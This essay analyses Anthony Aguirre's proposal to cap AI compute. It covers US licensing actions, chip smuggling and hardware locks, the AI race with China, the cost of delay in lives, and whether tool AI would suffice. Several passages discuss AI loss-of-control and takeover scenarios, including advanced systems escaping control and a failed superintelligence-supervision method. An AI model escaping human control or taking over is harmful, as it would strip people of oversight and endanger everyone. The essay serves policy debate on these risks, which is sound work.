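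Ten days later the Commerce Department found a basis in export controls, which it used to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5, but Americans lost access too. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from FAI, a think tank on the right. FAI called the result a de facto licensing regime. Lawfare reached a similar verdict in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Center for American Progress, on the left, did too in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and pointed out that the government had declined to publish its framework.

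This makes Aguirre's proposal look more feasible. His first stage needs a president to make the largest AI companies stop something on national security grounds, and the government has now done nearly that. But export controls govern what reaches foreigners, and Commerce applied them to models that the public was using. An order to halt a training run inside an American data centre would stretch the same law further, and a company with billions of dollars at stake might well challenge it in court.

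The episode is less encouraging on freedom. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", while accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A published cap in FLOP would have been better in one respect, because officials can't easily manipulate a number to punish a company they dislike. Aguirre's licensing rules would leave them more discretion, since someone has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. AEI, a free-market think tank that opposed the White House's vetting plan, adds that licensing can end up protecting established firms from new ones. Aguirre suggested in 2024 that a cap might do the reverse, because only the largest firms can afford the training runs it would forbid, though he expected the effect to be modest.

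Congress is now considering clearer powers. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three bills before Congress and the first to deal directly with the pace of development. A federal AI centre could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so that clause could give legal authority for a cap much like Aguirre's. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency power as a "targeted" one for serious and immediate dangers.

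The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If effective compute keeps growing fifteenfold a year, the rate estimated in the previous section, it will grow almost sixtyfold in that time. The bill is still a draft with a single Republican backer. Even Aguirre's own institute has been asking Congress for milder measures than his essay proposes. In September 2026 it signed a letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) that called for binding government standards and independent audits but did not mention limits on compute.

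### Power over other countries

The US already bans the sale of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the ban. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most were as fast as an H100, 140,000 chips would be more than enough to reach Aguirre's speed limit, which would take about 100,000, though the smugglers presumably sold them to many different buyers.

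In December 2026 Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips the company had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang acknowledged under oath, in a closed interview, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang had said in a written statement that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026). His defence is that Nvidia did not know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a Republican senator wants to see the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company.

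Both sides can cite the smuggling as evidence. A critic will say that if the US cannot track crates of chips, it cannot be expected to run a worldwide system of permissions. The critic can add that Nvidia, which says it did not know where its chips went, is the kind of company Aguirre would make governor by default. But present export controls depend mostly on paperwork and customs checks, whereas Aguirre's chips would report their location and stop working when their licences expired. A smuggled chip of that kind would be worth much less, as long as its lock held.

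Few chips, if any, had such a lock when Aguirre published version 4. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to show which country a chip is in, but that customers could choose whether to install it. A smuggler would not. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Their request suggests that the tools were not ready.

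Even with better locks on chips, the limit would be harder to enforce abroad than in the US. An American company that tampered with its chips would face prosecution, and its own staff might report it. A foreign government that did so would face only what other governments were willing to do, from cutting off its supply of new chips to much harsher measures. Aguirre says that at least the US and China must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, so he doesn't treat hardware as a substitute for consent. He admits that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". The next section discusses whether China would join at all.

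## What would a halt cost, in ground lost to rivals and in delayed benefits?

The usual objection in Washington to a halt is that China would carry on. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) assumes that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military rewards. A government that believes this would expect to lose ground to China with each month of a halt.

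Dean Ball helped to write that plan. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 podcast debate hosted by Shapira, he debated Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre. They argued about a statement the institute had just issued, which did not mention a compute cap but called for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

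Ball, one of the main drafters of America's race strategy, opposes a ban mostly for reasons unrelated to China. He did say it would be "a really big cost" for America to deliberately slow down while others did not. He called that point valid but moved on, because his main objection was to making companies get permission in advance. When Shapira asked for his nightmare, he named tyranny rather than losing to China. He pictured a few people controlling a tool of violence, a protected middle class living off rents, and a large underclass with little power over their own lives. He thinks licensing makes that outcome more likely.

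### How a race can end

Aguirre replies that nobody can win this race. He lists four possible endings:

1. The racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to.
2. One party builds strong AGI and then stops the others.
3. The racers destroy each other's capacity to continue.
4. Several parties keep racing and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre thinks only an agreed stop leaves people in charge without a catastrophe. Whoever gets an obedient AGI first would still have to stop their rivals, who would soon have one too. Using better weapons to stop them would be war, and cyberattacks would lead to war. He dismisses the idea that an AGI might persuade every rival to quit, or buy them all out. If rivals reach AGI at the same time, he expects that either their systems will escape control or several hostile powers will each hold something extremely dangerous.

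Aguirre's reply rests on the claim that AGI absorbs power instead of granting it. If he is right, an American lead only decides which country loses control first. He has since written a separate essay on this claim, *Control Inversion*, whose subtitle applies it to superintelligent agents.

If a leader can keep control of its AI, that argument fails and Aguirre has to rely on his forecast that rivals would attack. If the leader also deterred or outpaced its rivals, it would gain a great deal, and a country that had stayed out of the race would be worse off. Aguirre also gives little weight to a stalemate in which several countries have AGI, control it and deter each other. He says this "looks like war again", but nuclear powers have lived with something similar since 1949.

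In a note, Aguirre offers the Cold War as a hopeful precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements once they saw that neither could win a nuclear war. But both had tested the weapons by then and kept thousands of them, so this is a precedent for limiting a technology that both sides already have.

Tegmark told Shapira, in a related argument, that there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country wins by building AI tools it can control. The other is to release an uncontrollable superintelligence first, which he called a suicide race. A defence official could accept this and still ask what happens if China's AGI turns out to be controllable, since it might then outperform the tools. The two races are also hard to separate. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two, so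 a country competing to build the best tools will drift towards the Gate.

### Would China join, and how much lead is at stake?

Tegmark is confident that China will not allow a race to superintelligence, because its Communist Party likes control. He told Shapira that Elon Musk had warned senior officials in 2023 that a Chinese superintelligence would end up running China, and that the country's first AI regulations followed within a month. But China was already regulating AI before Musk visited at the end of May 2023. It had rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic media in January 2023, and it published draft rules for generative AI that April. These rules mainly govern what AI systems may show the public. They are good evidence that Beijing will restrain its companies when it sees a political threat, but not that it sees superintelligence as one.

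China's public statements fall well short of supporting a halt. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation to coordinate rules and spread access to the technology. Britain now wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China and the United States, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could sign such a compact without limiting anyone's compute, though agreeing on disclosure and checks would begin to establish the verification that a compute cap needs.

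America's lead over China is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs kept up their pace, the Chinese labs would catch up by about March 2027. The real gap is probably wider, since American labs have stronger unreleased models. Chinese labs might also slow down without American models to learn from. Even so, a year's pause by America alone would probably erase the lead.

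The same figure weakens the case for racing. After years of heavy spending, and with export controls holding China back, America leads by about three months, or roughly one doubling of effective compute at the fifteenfold annual growth estimated earlier. Such a small lead would do very little to help America stop a nuclear-armed rival. It would be decisive only if AI began to improve so fast that three months settled the contest, and then the leader would have almost no time to check that its own systems were safe.

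The threat to lift the American pause if other countries refuse to join partly answers the objection. In 2024 Aguirre asked for an indefinite pause, but under the 2025 plan America would risk months of progress rather than its whole position. It is a strange threat for him to make, because he thinks everyone loses the race that America would resume. If China's leaders agree with him, they will doubt that America would carry out the threat. It would work best on a government that fears an American victory more than it fears superintelligence.

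A pause by one company does almost no harm to rivals or patients and achieves very little. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors had not agreed to stop. This supports Aguirre's view that a limit has to bind every leading developer. It also means anyone proposing a national halt should say how much time it would gain if China did not join, and Aguirre gives no estimate.

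### What waiting costs in lives

Accelerationists object to delay even if every country joins. They argue that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to cure ageing and make people far richer, so each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Aguirre calls the wait for cures "a real cost", but says that cures would be of little use after a war or a collapse, and that if humanity holds off until AGI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

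A rough calculation shows what each side would have to believe. About 62 million people die each year. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. The table gives the cut in risk at which a delay saves as many present lives as it loses. It assumes, generously to the accelerationists, that AGI would start saving people as soon as it arrived.

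| Share of deaths that AGI would prevent and tools would not | Cut in risk needed for a 1-year delay | Cut in risk needed for a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |
| Half | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| A tenth | 0.076 points | 0.76 points |

An accelerationist can consistently accept a one-year delay that cuts risk by ten percentage points and refuse a ten-year delay that cuts it by one. But refusing the ten-year delay is right only if AGI would prevent more than about an eighth of all deaths, in addition to those that AI tools would prevent.

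Estimates of the risk differ far more than estimates of the benefit. Ball told Shapira that the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people was about 0.01%. Even if the takeover killed everyone, removing that risk would justify a delay of less than five days. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do not regulate. If losing control meant that everyone died, which he did not say, avoiding it would justify a delay of more than a century. Neither estimate is well supported. Ball offered no calculation, and Tegmark cited his own research on only one method of supervising a superintelligence, which failed 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario.

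Tegmark said that the world would be much better off with a safe superintelligence in 20 years than with a dash to build one in three. Over a billion people, about one in eight of those now alive, would die in those 17 extra years and never get the benefit, so "almost everyone" is too generous. The dash would still look like a bad gamble to anyone who puts the risk at 20%.

Ball and many accelerationists also doubt that waiting makes a technology safer. Cars, aircraft and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Ball told Shapira that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so a ban would leave the research to a licensed monopoly. Tegmark answered that learning from mistakes works only while a society can survive them, and that nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb and pay for the damage afterwards.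 He is right about the principle, but it does not show which AI systems are too dangerous for that kind of learning, and today's may not be. Aguirre's cap would allow much of the practical learning that Ball wants, because developers could keep using and fixing systems below it.

### Why should the successors be human?

Some accelerationists go further and question why human survival should count for so much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs any gain from faster progress, because extinction would wipe out an enormous number of future lives. These accelerationists reply that his argument holds for an asteroid but not for AI, because machines that replaced humanity would presumably build a civilisation of their own, perhaps a vast and happy one. On this view, the loss would be the eight billion people alive today, which is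 terrible but comparable with the deaths that delay would cause. They argue that anyone who still thinks the loss is astronomical is ranking the human species above other minds and needs to justify that ranking.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on Bostrom's numbers. It does not affect the table above, which counts only people now alive. It also depends on the machines' lives having value, and Aguirre points out that we have no reliable theory of consciousness for determining which systems can suffer. Accelerationists reply that, given this uncertainty, a machine civilisation might also be better than ours. But the uncertainty is a reason to wait if we are likely to learn something by waiting, because we could not undo a handover of the world to machines.

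Aguirre's position is easier to defend than the title *Keep the Future Human* suggests. He accepts that people may one day decide that running the world is "better left to the machines", if they can convince themselves that the machines would do it better and treat them well. He objects to a few companies making that decision for everyone during a race. People can oppose conquest by machines without believing that machines matter less than humans, just as they can oppose conquest by a happier and better-governed country without believing that foreigners matter less.

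### Is AGI inevitable?

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argued in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that a halt would only waste time because AGI is coming anyway. In its view, technologies arrive once their prerequisites exist, whoever invents them, and societies that refuse a powerful technology lose ground to those that accept it.

Aguirre calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". He points out that humanity gave up or chose not to pursue human cloning, genetic changes that children would inherit, and advanced biological weapons, and that no army has bred cloned supersoldiers. These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker than he needs. Cloning a person offers hardly any profit or military advantage. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make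 them. His best example may be inherited genetic changes. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and China imprisoned him. But China gave up very little by punishing him, whereas AGI might be worth a large share of the world economy.

The claim that AGI is inevitable is also in tension with the claim that a halt would lead to a billion deaths. If nobody can delay AGI, a halt cannot have that effect. Accelerationists can reconcile the two claims by saying that a halt would delay AGI without preventing it, but then they have accepted that governments can affect when AGI arrives, and the dispute is again about how valuable the extra years would be.

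### Would tools have been enough?

The benefits lost in a halt depend heavily on how much people could do without AGI. Aguirre argues that Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He says physics and medicine already have researchers who would gladly use better tools. A developer could use half its permitted compute to train a general model and the other half to make that model superhuman in one field. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without anything larger. He also cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues, in which automation raises wages up to a point, but wages collapse once AI can replace people entirely. Part of the growth lost in a halt might therefore never have reached workers, unless governments had redistributed it.

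Accelerationists answer that better protein-shape prediction will not cure cancer by itself, because a cure also needs trials, factories and hospitals, all of which they expect general agents to speed up. This is a serious objection to relying on narrow tools. But it also weakens their estimate of the benefits lost to a delay, since trials and factories would slow cures developed with AGI too, at least for the first few years.

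In September 2026, AI agents achieved something of the kind people hope for from AGI, which offers a test of the claim. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A year earlier, Ball had told Shapira that a ban might cover an AI that largely solved mathematics. He expected such an AI by about 2030 and thought it need not be dangerous.

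A general model whose agents work for days without supervision, at or beyond expert level, is not Tool AI. It would probably fall into Aguirre's third tier, where OpenAI would have needed official approval before training it. His speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s might not have stopped the agents, since 10,000 of them could each use 10^16 FLOP/s, the output of about ten H100 chips. Running them all at that rate for 88 hours would take 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3% of his cap on total computation. The model would have exceeded the cap if its training took more than the remaining 97%.

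Two months later, people working with AI went further. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) described a proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. AI did much of the work, but two mathematicians directed it. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about the pair's earlier, unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, people supplied part of the first proof too.

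This is decent evidence for Aguirre's claim that experts with AI can match autonomous agents, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It does not show that the experts could have done it with the weaker models his cap would allow after a few years of reductions.
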